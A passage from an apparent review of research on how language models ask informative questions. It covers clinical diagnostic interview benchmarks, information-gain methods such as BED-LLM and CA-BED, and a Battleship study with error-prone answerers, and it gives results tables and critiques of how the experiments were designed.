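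Comparing each model's gain with what the full record would add, as above for GPT-4, reduces the problem. *ALFA* (2025), a study of how to train models to ask better clinical questions, solves it another way. Llama-3.1-8B always decides when to stop and gives the final answer, and only the model that writes the questions changes, so any difference in accuracy must come from the questions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues built new clinical tasks from decision trees, in which the same opening information leads to several outcomes, so always choosing the most likely one fails.

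### Interviews without answer options

Researchers can also remove the answer options. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) does this in CRAFT-MD, a test with 2,000 written cases, 1,800 of them from MedQA. One model interviews a simulated patient, who answers in everyday language, and then gives a diagnosis. Another model checks whether that diagnosis matches the correct one.

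The table shows accuracy in percent, with four answer options before the slash and no options after it. In the "summarised" condition, the model reads a one-paragraph summary of what the patient revealed in the interview.

| Model | Opening only | Interview | Interview, summarised | Full written case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52.0 / 13.3 | 62.7 / 26.4 | 66.9 / 27.2 | 82.0 / 48.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43.5 / 12.3 | 46.7 / 16.9 | 50.7 / 17.4 | 65.7 / 37.5 |
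| Mistral-v2-7B | 44.8 / 5.6 | 42.6 / 6.6 | 51.3 / 5.6 | 63.7 / 22.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 30.4 / 6.5 | 31.9 / 6.6 | 33.5 / 8.1 | 39.5 / 16.9 |

When GPT-4 had only the opening description, removing the answer options lowered its accuracy from 52 to 13 percent, so about three quarters of its correct answers had depended on seeing the options. Interviewing the patient doubled its accuracy without options but raised it by only a fifth with them. In both formats, though, interviewing closed a similar share of the gap between accuracy from the opening description and accuracy from the full written case, at 36 and 37 percent. This is some evidence that the share of the gap closed is a better measure of interviewing than the final score.

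GPT-4 gained much more from asking questions here than in the basic version of *MediQ*, perhaps because the instructions differed. Johri and colleagues told the model to ask about symptoms, medical history, medications and family history until it was confident, whereas in *MediQ* it could answer immediately and usually did.

All four models did much better with the written case than with the interview. Part of the loss came from the conversational format. When given answer options, Mistral did slightly worse after an interview than with the patient's opening statement alone, but 6.5 points better than with the opening when it was given a summary of the interview. Using the summary closed 4 points of GPT-4's 19-point gap between the interview and the written case. The other 15 points probably reflect facts that GPT-4 never obtained, or that the patient described less precisely. For example,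 one written case mentions blisters that broke only under firmer pressure, while the patient began by describing a sudden rash with blisters.

Summarising no longer reliably helped GPT-4 when the answer options were removed. Reorganising the facts may be enough to choose among four named diseases but not to think of the right one without a list.

### A gatekeeper that also reports test results

Doctors can order tests as well as ask questions, and tests differ greatly in cost. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), added tests to the interview. It used 304 difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine had published for teaching. Each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The model can then ask questions, order tests or commit to one final diagnosis, which it must produce without a list of options.

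The answerer is a *gatekeeper*, OpenAI's model o4-mini, which has the entire case file, including the diagnosis. It follows rules that physicians wrote:

- It reveals a finding only if the model asks for it or orders the right test.
- It refuses vague requests, so "blood work" is not enough and the model must name a particular test.
- It does not interpret results or give hints.
- If the published case does not mention a requested fact or test, it invents a plausible result and does not say that it has done so.

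The researchers added the last rule after a pilot study. The gatekeeper had at first replied "Not Available", which revealed that the questioner was on the wrong track and penalised sensible lines of inquiry that the original doctors had not followed. Physicians later reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies. They flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

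Invented results may still make a case easier. In one printed example, a woman has breathlessness, swelling and thickened tissue around her heart and kidneys. The questioner first orders a blood test for IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, and the gatekeeper invents a normal result. The questioner then turns to Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare blood disorder, and the gatekeeper invents biopsy and leg X-ray results with the typical signs of that disease. A model that has been given the diagnosis may well produce clearer results than a real laboratory would, even if it follows the rules about hints.

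Any number of questions in a row counted as one visit and cost $300. Nori and colleagues based test prices on the published charges of a large US health system. The judge, OpenAI's o3, counted a diagnosis as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true one. When physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with o3's grade on five.

### Accuracy and the cost of tests

Nori and colleagues tested models available by mid-2025, both with a simple prompt and with a procedure they call MAI-DxO. In this procedure, a single model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, and another picks the tests that would best distinguish them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests, and a fifth checks the requests for errors. The second doctor's method is an informal version of choosing by expected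 information gain, which other researchers have calculated explicitly for diagnostic questions.

| Questioner | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, simple prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 as a panel, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

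Models that spent more tended to be more accurate, and Nori and colleagues conclude that gathering information remains crucial even for the best systems. This comparison is weak evidence, because a more capable model may both order more tests and understand the results better. The results for o3 alone are more useful. When its spending as a panel tripled from about $2,400 to $7,200, its accuracy rose by less than 6 points, so a few well-chosen requests provided most of the benefit.

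In one case, a question replaced expensive tests. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. With the simple prompt, o3 suspected an antibiotic was responsible, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital and asked about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795.

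The panel's savings are partly due to the instructions. The simple prompt told the model to request enough questions and tests to reach a diagnosis and did not mention cost, while one of the panel's five members had the job of limiting spending. Adding a sentence about cost to the simple prompt would make the comparison fairer. The panel without a budget significantly improved the accuracy of most models other than o3, whose gain of 3.3 points could be due to chance.

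### The restrictions on the physicians

The physicians' 20 percent figure requires equally careful interpretation. The researchers recruited 21 doctors from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years of experience. Seventeen were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists. In practice, they would refer many of these patients to specialists.

The doctors also had to work without search engines, language models or other online medical sources. Nori and colleagues set this rule because the cases are on the internet and a search could have revealed the answers. But it also kept the doctors from consulting references they use every day, while the models had been trained on much of the same medical literature. On average, the doctors spent 11.8 minutes on each case, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests. The most accurate doctor solved 41 percent of the cases.

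The doctors worked on only the 56 most recent cases, while the models' scores in the table cover all 304. The models tended to do better on the recent cases, so this difference did not favour them. Most of the recent cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so memory of the published answers is unlikely to explain the results.

Models can solve very difficult cases in the benchmark from a short opening and the information they request. This doesn't show that they ask better questions than doctors, because the two groups also differ in how many rare diseases they can recognise. Giving both groups the complete case file would show how much of the gap between them remains when neither has to ask questions. The benchmark also contains no healthy patients, so it can't measure how often a model would diagnose a healthy person with a serious illness.

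### One hundred patients in a Boston clinic

Unlike simulated patients, real patients may not begin with a relevant complaint or answer from a complete record. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE with people who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care clinic. In earlier simulations with actors, AMIE had matched or outperformed primary care doctors on several measures.

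AMIE used general Gemini 2.5 models without extra medical training. During each conversation, it listed possible diagnoses and missing facts, and used both to choose its questions. One hundred patients completed a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before their appointment, and a physician watched each one in case of danger. The physicians never had to stop a conversation, although one corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming.

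Eight weeks after the appointments, doctors established the final diagnoses from the medical records of the 98 patients who had attended. AMIE had listed the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, first in 56 percent of cases, in the top three in 75 percent, and in the top seven in 90 percent.

These figures can't be compared directly with the results from the journal cases because the Boston patients had ordinary, non-emergency complaints and AMIE could offer several diagnoses instead of one. The study had no group in which AMIE suggested diagnoses from the first complaint alone. As the MediQ cases showed, a model may get many common conditions right without an interview, so the 90 percent does not measure how much the questions helped.

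AMIE may also have influenced the diagnoses used to score it. The clinic's doctors received the conversation and AMIE's list before the appointment, although in 16 of 60 surveys they said they had not had a chance to read them. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, which often rested on the doctor's judgement. AMIE scored somewhat higher in those cases than in the 46 with a confirming test. Its suggestions may have swayed some doctors, or the conditions in those cases may have been easier to recognise.

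The same problem affects the comparison with the doctors, because many of them had already seen AMIE's suggestions. Evaluators who did not know the source of each list rated AMIE's diagnoses and the doctors' about equally, but the doctors could also examine the patient. The evaluators found no significant difference in safety between the two sets of treatment plans, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The comparison of treatment plans is more reliable because neither the doctors nor the patients saw AMIE's plans.

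Two people in the clinic had to leave the study during the conversation because they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their chart, and the study excluded their concerns. One related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. Simulations built from finished records leave out this difficulty. In *MediQ*, the opening complaint always comes from the same record as the answer, so a model never has to discover that the patient came about something else.

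The patients who took part were probably easier to interview than most. All could use a computer and had English recorded as their primary language, and they were younger than the clinic's usual urgent-care patients. Only 140 agreed to take part during a period with 1,452 urgent appointments.

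## Choosing questions by computed information gain in Twenty Questions

In the panel of simulated doctors, one member chose the tests that seemed most likely to separate the leading diagnoses. A program can replace that judgement by estimating the expected information gain of each question the model is considering. The model then asks the question with the highest estimate. The example with eight suspects included a list of names and the right reply for each, but most real tasks include neither, so the program has to get both from the language model.

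BED-LLM, a method by Choudhury and colleagues, does this without any training, so it works with existing models. BED stands for Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics that grew out of Lindley's measure.

### From a list of candidates to a question

Suppose the target is a famous person, and the replies so far have established that he is male and was born in the 20th century. One turn goes like this:

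1. The model lists 15 famous people who might fit.
2. The program checks each of them against every earlier reply and removes those who contradict one.
3. The model sees the remaining candidates and proposes 15 yes/no questions that would divide them.
4. The program estimates the information gain of each question.
5. The questioner asks the best one and adds the reply to the record.

When only one candidate is left, the questioner asks whether that is the target.

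Getting a varied list of candidates is difficult. When the researchers asked a model 200 separate times for a random famous person who fitted the clues, it kept giving the same few names, such as Vincent van Gogh. They therefore ask for the whole list in one reply, tell the model to vary it, and treat everyone on it as equally likely. Candidates who still fit the clues after one turn stay on the list for the next, and the model can add more in up to three rounds.

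The second step is necessary because models propose candidates that contradict earlier answers. In one game, earlier answers had established that the person was male and associated with civil rights, yet GPT-4o-mini's 15 candidates included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. With two women on the list, asking again whether the person is male would appear to gain 0.57 bits but would gain nothing. To catch such errors, the program tells the model to assume that the target is a particular candidate, such as Rosa Parks, and checks the probability the model then assigns to each answer already received. If that probability is below 20 percent for any earlier question, the program removes the candidate.

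### Two sources of uncertainty about a reply

The program estimates EIG in its second form, as uncertainty about the reply minus the uncertainty that would remain if the questioner knew the target. For a question x, a reply y and N candidates c₁ to c_N:

EIG(x) ≈ H[p̂(y)] − (1/N) · Σ H[p(y | cₙ, x)]

p̂(y) = (1/N) · Σ p(y | cₙ, x)

The estimate uses p(y | cₙ, x), the probability the model assigns to reply y on the assumption that cₙ is the target. Averaging this probability over the candidates gives p̂(y), the overall forecast of the reply. The first term of the estimate is the entropy of p̂(y), and the second is the average entropy of p(y | cₙ, x) across the candidates. Where possible, the program reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from the model's internal scores, which is less noisy than sampling many answers and counting them.

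Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the calculation with made-up numbers for five questions about the famous man. The candidates include Barack Obama, Steve Irwin, Hugh Laurie, Banksy and Elvis Presley.

| Question | Uncertainty about the reply | Average uncertainty if the target were known | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in Antarctica? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Was he born in the 19th century? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
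| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

Figures like those for "European?" arise if the model assigns a 97.5 percent probability to "yes" for each of the two European men named and to "no" for each of the other three. The overall forecast is then about 40 percent "yes", which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Each separate forecast has an entropy of only 0.17 bits, so the question's expected information gain is 0.80 bits.

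The reply to the question about metal is almost as hard to predict, but for a different reason. Nobody knows which kind of metal Obama or Laurie prefers. If the model gives each man a 30 percent chance of "yes", both terms are about 0.88 bits and cancel out, so the reply wouldn't help to identify either man.

A method that uses only the first term would rate the two questions about equally. Several earlier methods in effect used only that term, because they assumed that each candidate determines the reply and then chose the question that split the candidates most evenly. The assumption holds in Active Task Disambiguation, where a question is a test input and a given program always returns the same output, but it fails for ordinary questions about people. Dropping the second term doesn't save any computation, because both terms use the same probabilities.

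To check whether fifteen candidates were enough to represent all famous men, the researchers tracked the estimates for five questions at one point in a game as the list grew to 85 people. The ranking of the questions had stopped changing by the time the list reached ten. Only the ranking matters for choosing a question, but one position in one game is limited evidence.

### Results on animals, celebrities and things

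The main experiment used three sets of 100 targets: animals, celebrities and a mixed set ranging from clothing to mythical creatures. The questioner received the category but not the list of targets. The experiment tested six models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large and Qwen2.5-72B. In the main runs, a separate copy of the same model answered the questions.

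The table shows the success rate after 20 questions, in percent. The last three columns are averages over the six models.

| Method | GPT-4o, animals | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 45 | 36 | 28 | 27 |
| Written reasoning before each question | 62 | 44 | 41 | 34 |
| Most even split of the candidates | 83 | 75 | 52 | 40 |
| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 74 | 52 |
| BED-LLM, first term only | 88 | 76 | 55 | 42 |
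| BED-LLM, model judges which question is best | 70 | 50 | 35 | 30 |
| BED-LLM, uncertainty measured over the candidates | 70 | 61 | 39 | 28 |
| BED-LLM, no filtering of candidates | 25 | 33 | 29 | 18 |

BED-LLM had the highest score in all 18 combinations of model and set. Choudhury and colleagues report an average gain over plain prompting of 37.4 percentage points. The average gain across the 18 results behind the table is about 40 points. The reported figure may be lower because it also includes runs in which a different model answered the questions.

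Splitting a filtered list of candidates evenly accounts for about 25 of those 40 points, and BED-LLM adds the other 15. Most of these 15 come from the second term of the estimate, since removing it lowers the average almost to the level of even splits. The drop is about 20 points for celebrities and about ten for the other two sets. The larger drop for celebrities fits the example above, because people have many traits, such as musical tastes, that a model can't look up.

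### Filtering and explicit calculation

Without filtering, GPT-4o found only 25 percent of the animals, 20 points fewer than with a plain prompt. Calculating information gain exactly but over the wrong candidates is evidently worse than not calculating it, because it leads the questioner to ask about distinctions that earlier replies have already settled.

But filtering also affects the final guess, which comes from the same list. A questioner that fails to use an earlier reply can ask excellent questions and still name a woman when the target is a man. The 25 percent therefore reflects both poorer questions and poorer use of the replies, and the experiment can't separate the two. The same is true of part of BED-LLM's lead over the plain prompt, because the plain prompt's guesses come from the unfiltered model.

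Another version of BED-LLM helps to limit how large that part can be. The model had the filtered candidates and the same kind of list of possible questions, but it picked the question itself instead of using the calculation. GPT-4o found 70 percent of the animals this way, compared with 93 percent with the calculation. Over all 18 combinations, the average was 39 percent, compared with 30 for the plain prompt and 71 for BED-LLM. Filtering and a prepared list therefore added only about 8 points when the model chose the question, and the calculation added another 32, so the models could write good questions but couldn't reliably recognise the best one.

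The version that measures uncertainty over the candidates uses the first form of EIG. It asks the model how likely each reply is, then measures how uncertain the model would be about the target after each reply. The two forms are equal for any consistent set of probabilities, as the example of the eight suspects showed, but a language model's probabilities are not consistent. The probabilities it gives the candidates after a reply may not match what Bayes' rule would derive from its forecasts of that reply. The researchers argue that a model's uncertainty is easier to trust over two short replies than over every possible name, and the results support this. The first form averaged 42 percent, 29 points below BED-LLM, and took 41 hours to play the 100 animal games with Qwen2.5-72B.

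BED-LLM took two and a half hours for those games, almost six times as long as the plain prompt's 26 minutes. Extra computation can't explain its lead over the even-split method, which took about as long. It might explain a little of the lead over the plain prompt, but the models that used extra computation for written reasoning gained only 9 points on average.

The benefit also shrinks when the questioner can ask more questions. In games of up to 50 questions with Qwen2.5-72B, BED-LLM stayed ahead at every turn, but the other methods caught up on the easier targets.

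### A different answerer

Using the same model as questioner and answerer may make the calculation look better than it would with a human answerer. If Llama-3.1-8B wrongly classifies an axolotl as a reptile, the questioner's prediction will match the answerer's wrong answer, and the filter will keep the axolotl on the list when that answer should rule it out. With a better-informed answerer, the questioner's error would eliminate the correct target.

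Choudhury and colleagues tested this by using different models as questioner and answerer, and BED-LLM still did better than plain prompting and choosing questions that split the candidates evenly. This is reassuring, but two language models probably agree with each other more than either agrees with a person, who may misunderstand a question or not know the answer.

### Five questions about film tastes

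A person's taste in films is a less definite target than an animal, and no list of possible tastes exists. The researchers took the ratings of 200 real users of MovieLens, a film recommendation service, and had OpenAI's o3 turn each user's ratings into a paragraph about their likes and dislikes. The answerer played the user described in the paragraph. The questioner could ask five questions, each with four specific options and "none of the above", and recommended ten films after every reply. The answerer then rated each film from 1 to 5 for how well it suited the paragraph.

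Each candidate here was a whole paragraph describing a possible user. Each turn, the program compared eight questions, using at least five candidates when possible. It had to use the full estimate because a paragraph about someone's film tastes rarely determines their answer to a question.

BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those from plain prompting, while the version with only the first term did no better than plain prompting. The gains were smaller than in Twenty Questions, mainly because plain prompting already worked fairly well. They were clearest when the questioner and answerer came from different model families. The test shows that the questions helped recover what was in the paragraph, but no real viewer rated the films, so it doesn't show whether people would enjoy the recommendations more.

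### Reruns with other models

Two groups have since rerun BED-LLM to compare it with their own methods, which train the questioner, and both found weaker results. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) tested two smaller versions of Qwen2.5, a model family from the original experiment. BED-LLM greatly improved results for the 7-billion-parameter version. With the 14-billion-parameter version, it did well on plants but substantially worse than plain prompting on animals, even though the targets were the same 100 animals Choudhury and colleagues used. It was also 25 to 36 times slower than plain prompting.

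*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) tested BED-LLM with a newer model, Google's small Gemma-4-E4B, on animals, plants, celebrities and countries. BED-LLM did only modestly better than the same model reasoning before each question. In some categories, it found fewer targets and its questions gained less information than those of the model without reasoning. An average BED-LLM game took about 40 minutes, 61 times as long as a game with the model the group trained.

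Kriz and colleagues suggest that the small model could not supply good candidates or good forecasts of the replies. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B went from 8 to 63 percent on animals in the original experiment. But that model answered its own questions. In both reruns a much stronger model gave the replies, so the questioner's factual errors would have hurt its results more. Hartmann and colleagues also used a stricter rule, counting a game as won only if the questioner named the target in one of its 20 questions. The original experiment also accepted a correct best guess after the last reply.

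Neither group tested a leading model from 2026. The reruns show that when a small questioner faces a stronger answerer, BED-LLM is less dependable than the original results suggested. They don't settle whether a model that knows its subject well still needs the information-gain calculation.

### When the best next question is the wrong one

BED-LLM chooses questions greedily, considering only the next reply. Greedy selection can fail badly when one question makes later ones useful. Suppose the eight suspects are equally likely and ten people were in the street on the night of the burglary. Only one of the ten saw the culprit, and the other nine answer "I don't know" to every question. The questioner has four questions, and each time it can either ask one of the ten a yes/no question or ask a guard which of them is the witness.

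The guard's reply gives no information about who did it, so its gain is 0 bits. Asking a random passer-by whether the culprit is left-handed has a one-in-ten chance of gaining 1 bit, so its expected gain is 0.1 bits. A greedy questioner therefore asks the passer-by. If the reply is "I don't know", it asks another passer-by, because the gain from asking the guard is still 0 bits. The greedy questioner names the culprit in 35 percent of games.

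A questioner that plans ahead asks the guard first. It then asks the witness three questions that each halve the remaining possibilities, and it is always right. Looking two questions ahead is enough to find this plan, because asking the guard and then the witness gains 1 bit in total, while asking two passers-by gains 0.3 bits on average.

A program looks ahead by building a tree. It starts with several possible first questions and gives each one a branch for every possible reply. At the end of each branch, the model proposes follow-up questions, which branch in the same way. The program estimates how uncertain the questioner would be at the end of each path and works backwards to find the most promising first question.

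### Uncertainty of Thoughts

An influential early version of this idea came from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty of Thoughts*. At each point in the tree, their method has the model propose questions and divide the remaining candidates into those for which the reply would be "yes" and those for which it would be "no". Each candidate belongs to exactly one group. The expected gain of a question is then simply the entropy of its reply, which the method adjusts to penalise uneven splits more heavily:

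score = H(reply) / (1 + |p_yes − p_no| / λ)

Here p_yes and p_no are the shares of the two groups, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method adds up the scores along each path of up to three questions. It weights the two replies by their probabilities and takes a plain average over the follow-up questions.

When GPT-4 had a full list of the possible targets, choosing questions by computed information gain raised its success rate on 111 everyday items from 50.5 percent with a plain prompt to 71.2 percent. On a set of equipment faults, the rate rose from 43.7 to 67.3 percent. Hu and colleagues report an improvement of 38.1 percent across all the models they tested, but that figure is relative to the starting rate. For GPT-4 with the full list, the average gain over five sets of problems was about 15 percentage points.

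They also compared methods at equal computation, which few experiments on question-asking do. With each method using about 9,000 tokens, theirs averaged 92.5 percent on two sets of simple medical cases, while a tree search in which the model rated the questions itself reached 86.7 percent. This agrees with BED-LLM's finding that calculating information gain works better than asking the model to judge questions. The comparison is weaker evidence about planning, because they found that their method already worked well when it looked only one step ahead.

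When *Game of Thought* (2026) reran the method on newer models, mainly GPT-4.1, the instruction to divide the items as evenly as possible led the models to ask whether the item's name began with a letter from A to M. The Polish quiz show had the same problem. Information gain alone can't exclude such questions because they are perfectly informative, so the researchers had to add an instruction against them.

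### Keeping candidates that one reply contradicts

The more serious weakness of *Uncertainty of Thoughts* is that it permanently removes every candidate that contradicts a reply. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because a patient without a fever may still have COVID-19. *CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a probability for every candidate. The model gives a numerical likelihood of each reply for each candidate, and the program uses these to update the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

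The program also assumes that the model's figures are sometimes wrong, so it discounts them. Under the published formula, when a candidate flatly contradicts a reply, its weight relative to a candidate that fits drops to 30 percent of what it was, so later replies can restore it. The questioner stops when one candidate reaches 80 percent or the questions run out.

CA-BED also values the tree on the assumption that the questioner will choose the best follow-up question after each reply. *Uncertainty of Thoughts* instead averages over the follow-ups, as if the questioner would choose one at random. If a reply leads to three possible follow-ups worth 1, 0.2 and 0.2 bits, CA-BED counts 1 bit, while *Uncertainty of Thoughts* counts about 0.47 bits.

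Arnould and colleagues tested both methods with DeepSeek-V3.2 as questioner and answerer, on the same 111 everyday items and on the 100 detective cases from AR-Bench. The table shows the share of correct answers. For the third row, they gave *Uncertainty of Thoughts* the same discounting and stopping rule as CA-BED.

| Method | Everyday items | Detective cases |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 57.7% | 27.6% |
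| *Uncertainty of Thoughts* | 60.4% | 29.0% |
| *Uncertainty of Thoughts*, discounted | 90.1% | 33.0% |
| CA-BED | 82.9% | 46.0% |
| CA-BED with multiple-choice questions | 89.2% | 38.0% |

The original *Uncertainty of Thoughts* barely improved on the plain prompt, although its questions were nearly ideal by its own measure. It needed 7.2 questions on average for 111 items, which have an entropy of 6.8 bits, so it must have split them almost evenly. Yet it was wrong in 40 percent of games. A 7 percent chance of wrongly removing the target at each question would be enough to produce this error rate. Discounting the replies raised its success rate by 30 percentage points but lengthened games to 12.8 questions.

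On the everyday items, the gain came from tolerating an occasional bad reply, and CA-BED's other features added no measurable benefit. On the detective cases, CA-BED solved 46 percent and the discounted version of *Uncertainty of Thoughts* solved 33 percent, but CA-BED's interviews were also longer, at 7.9 turns compared with 5.3. When the discounted version had to continue to the limit of ten turns, it solved 41 percent, which is too close to CA-BED's score to distinguish the two methods with only 100 cases.

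Multiple-choice questions shortened CA-BED's games on everyday items from 12.8 to 8.8 questions, as expected, since each reply can carry more than 1 bit. They worsened results in the detective cases, which Arnould and colleagues attribute to the model struggling to write options that did not overlap.

Another result complicates the claim that CA-BED asks better questions. The researchers gave the finished conversations to a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 and had it name the answer. It identified the murderer in 94.9 percent of the detective cases when given the plain-prompt conversations, but in only 43.0 percent when given the CA-BED conversations. The difference was smaller for everyday items, at 94.6 percent with the plain prompt and 85.6 percent with CA-BED.

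Arnould and colleagues suggest that a plain prompt leads to more direct guesses, and that a confirmed guess makes the conversation easy to interpret. Something like this probably happened, since undergraduates solved only 80 percent of AR-Bench's detective cases. Even so, there is no sign in the test that CA-BED collected more evidence. Its advantage may come from keeping track of the replies.

CA-BED helps newer models. On the everyday items, it raised GPT-5.4-nano's score from 28.8 to 82.0 percent and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite's from 61.3 to 82.9 percent. Part of the gain may come from the list of 111 items that CA-BED starts with, because the researchers describe the plain prompt as containing only the conversation so far. When Hu and colleagues added the list to a plain prompt for the same items, five models gained between 2 and 17 points.

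The number of paths in a tree grows quickly with its depth. With three questions at each point, two replies to each and a depth of two, CA-BED evaluates (3 × 2)² = 36 paths every turn, and a third level would make it 216. The program stores each forecast and reuses it, since the probability that a penguin can fly doesn't depend on where in the tree the question comes up. The method is still slower and more expensive than a plain prompt. The researchers ran GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite only on the everyday items, because these models cost much more to use than DeepSeek-V3.2.

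### The benefit of looking ahead

Comparing CA-BED with a plain prompt can't show whether planning helps, because the two differ in too many other ways, and Arnould and colleagues did not report a version that considers only the next reply. Kriz and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of planning. One of their experiments, adapted from a test called Cube-NM, has the same structure as the guard and witness case. A program has to identify which of 32 diseases a patient has. It has 24 tests in three groups, and only one group works for a given patient. Another test reveals which group works but nothing about the disease.

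They trained one small model to maximise the information from the next test result alone, and another to maximise the information from the next two results combined. The second model learned to start with the test that reveals the working group. After one test, it identified 3.1 percent of diseases, compared with 5.2 percent for the first model. After five tests, it identified 75.0 percent, compared with 30.2 percent. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the theory predicts such a gap on a task designed so that greedy selection does poorly.

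Looking several questions ahead helps much less in ordinary Twenty Questions. Kriz and colleagues took positions from animal games, had GPT-5 propose four questions for each, and simulated how the game would continue. Early in the game, the question with the highest immediate information gain was also the best over several turns in only 20 to 40 percent of positions. After eight to ten questions, the figure was 60 to 70 percent. But looking ahead only slightly reduced the number of animals left. Selecting questions for the next reply alone left an average of 28.0 animals after two questions, compared with 25.8 when looking two questions ahead.

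That difference amounts to about 0.1 bits, which may be too high. The program estimated the value of each question from only eight simulated games, and if it used the same games to choose the best question and to score it, questions that did well by chance would look better than they were. When the researchers trained models on animal games to look two questions ahead, the gain over three questions was less than 0.02 bits per question.

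Greedy selection works well in Twenty Questions because the player can nearly always find another question that splits the remaining animals fairly evenly. A doctor who must order a scan before knowing which specialist to consult faces a problem more like the one in the guard example.

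## Collaborative Battleship with unreliable answers

A doctor can't assume every answer is correct, and often has to start treatment before the diagnosis is certain. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) studies both problems with a version of Battleship in which the questioner can shoot at any time and the replies may be wrong.

### The game and its human players

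Four ships, each two to five squares long, lie hidden on an eight-by-eight grid. The questioner, or *captain*, sees only the squares it has already fired at. On each turn it either fires at another square or asks a question. The answerer, or *spotter*, sees the whole board but may reply only "yes" or "no". The captain has 40 shots and 15 questions, and the game ends when it has sunk every ship or run out of shots.

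There are about 2³⁰ possible boards, or 30 bits of uncertainty if all are equally likely. Fifteen yes/no answers provide at most 15 bits on average, so the captain has to learn much of what it needs by firing.

Players in the Battleship study by Rothe and colleagues could ask any question with a one-word answer. A long enough "word" could encode the position of every ship, so Grand and colleagues allowed only "yes" and "no" as answers.

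The researchers recruited 42 people online and put them in pairs. Each pair played six games, swapping roles between games, which gave 126 games on 18 different boards. A hit earned 20 cents and a miss cost 10. They then worked out the right answer to each question and kept the 931 on which all annotators agreed. The human spotters had answered 92.5 percent of these correctly.

Pairs that asked more questions also aimed better, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that the questions helped, because more careful players may do both.

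The wrong answers had several causes. One captain asked whether the red ship was close to the green one, and the spotter said no, but all the annotators said yes. Another spotter wrongly said the orange ship was vertical, but the false reply was useful because the captain's next shot hit the green ship. A third captain blamed a run of misses on the spotter and began the next question with "you lied".

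### The value of a reply that may be wrong

Suppose the spotter gives the wrong reply with probability e, and the true answer is yes with probability p. The captain hears "yes" either when the answer is yes and the spotter gets it right, or when the answer is no and the spotter gets it wrong. The total probability is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, or e + (1 − 2e)p. The expected information gain is then

EIG = H(e + (1 − 2e)p) − H(e)

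where H(x) is the entropy of a reply that is "yes" with probability x. This is the second form of EIG from the example of the eight suspects, where the answerer was truthful and the second term was zero. Here it is H(e), because even someone who knew the board could not predict the spotter's mistakes.

For a question that splits the possibilities evenly, p is ½ and the first term is 1 bit at any error rate. With a perfect spotter, H(e) is 0 and the question yields the full bit. With a 10 percent error rate, H(e) is 0.47 bits, so the question yields only 0.53 bits. The loss is this large because the captain doesn't know which replies are wrong.

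| Error rate | Even split | "Is it Anna?" (one chance in eight) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 0.54 bit |
| 5% | 0.71 bit | 0.35 bit |
| 10% | 0.53 bit | 0.25 bit |
| 20% | 0.28 bit | 0.13 bit |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

Finding one item among a million takes 20 questions if each splits the remaining items evenly and every reply is true. If 10 percent of replies are wrong, each provides only 0.53 bits, and the search takes about 38 questions. *The entropy of lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2018) analyses a related game in which the answerer may lie a fixed number of times. By its formula, each permitted lie adds roughly 4.3 questions when there are a million equally likely items. About four of the 38 replies would be wrong, and four lies add about 17 questions. That gives a total of about 37, close to the 38 from the first calculation.

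If the error rate is the same for every question, errors lower each question's gain but don't change the ranking, so the question with the most even split is still the best choice. *On Decentralized Estimation with Active Queries* (2013) describes a proof that splitting the probability in half each time is the best policy for reducing entropy under such errors.

But error rates vary between questions. The human spotters answered 92.8 percent of straightforward questions correctly, but 81.6 percent of vague ones, such as those about ships "near" the centre. At these rates, a vague question that splits the boards evenly should yield about 0.31 bits of information, while a clear question with a one-in-four chance of "yes" should yield 0.49. A method that assumes a single error rate would choose the vague question. Grand and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, that their method uses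 one fixed rate instead of estimating each spotter's reliability.

### Keeping every candidate

The captain's beliefs also have to allow for mistakes. After each reply, the program multiplies the probability of every board that fits the reply by 1 − e, and that of every board that contradicts it by e. It then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

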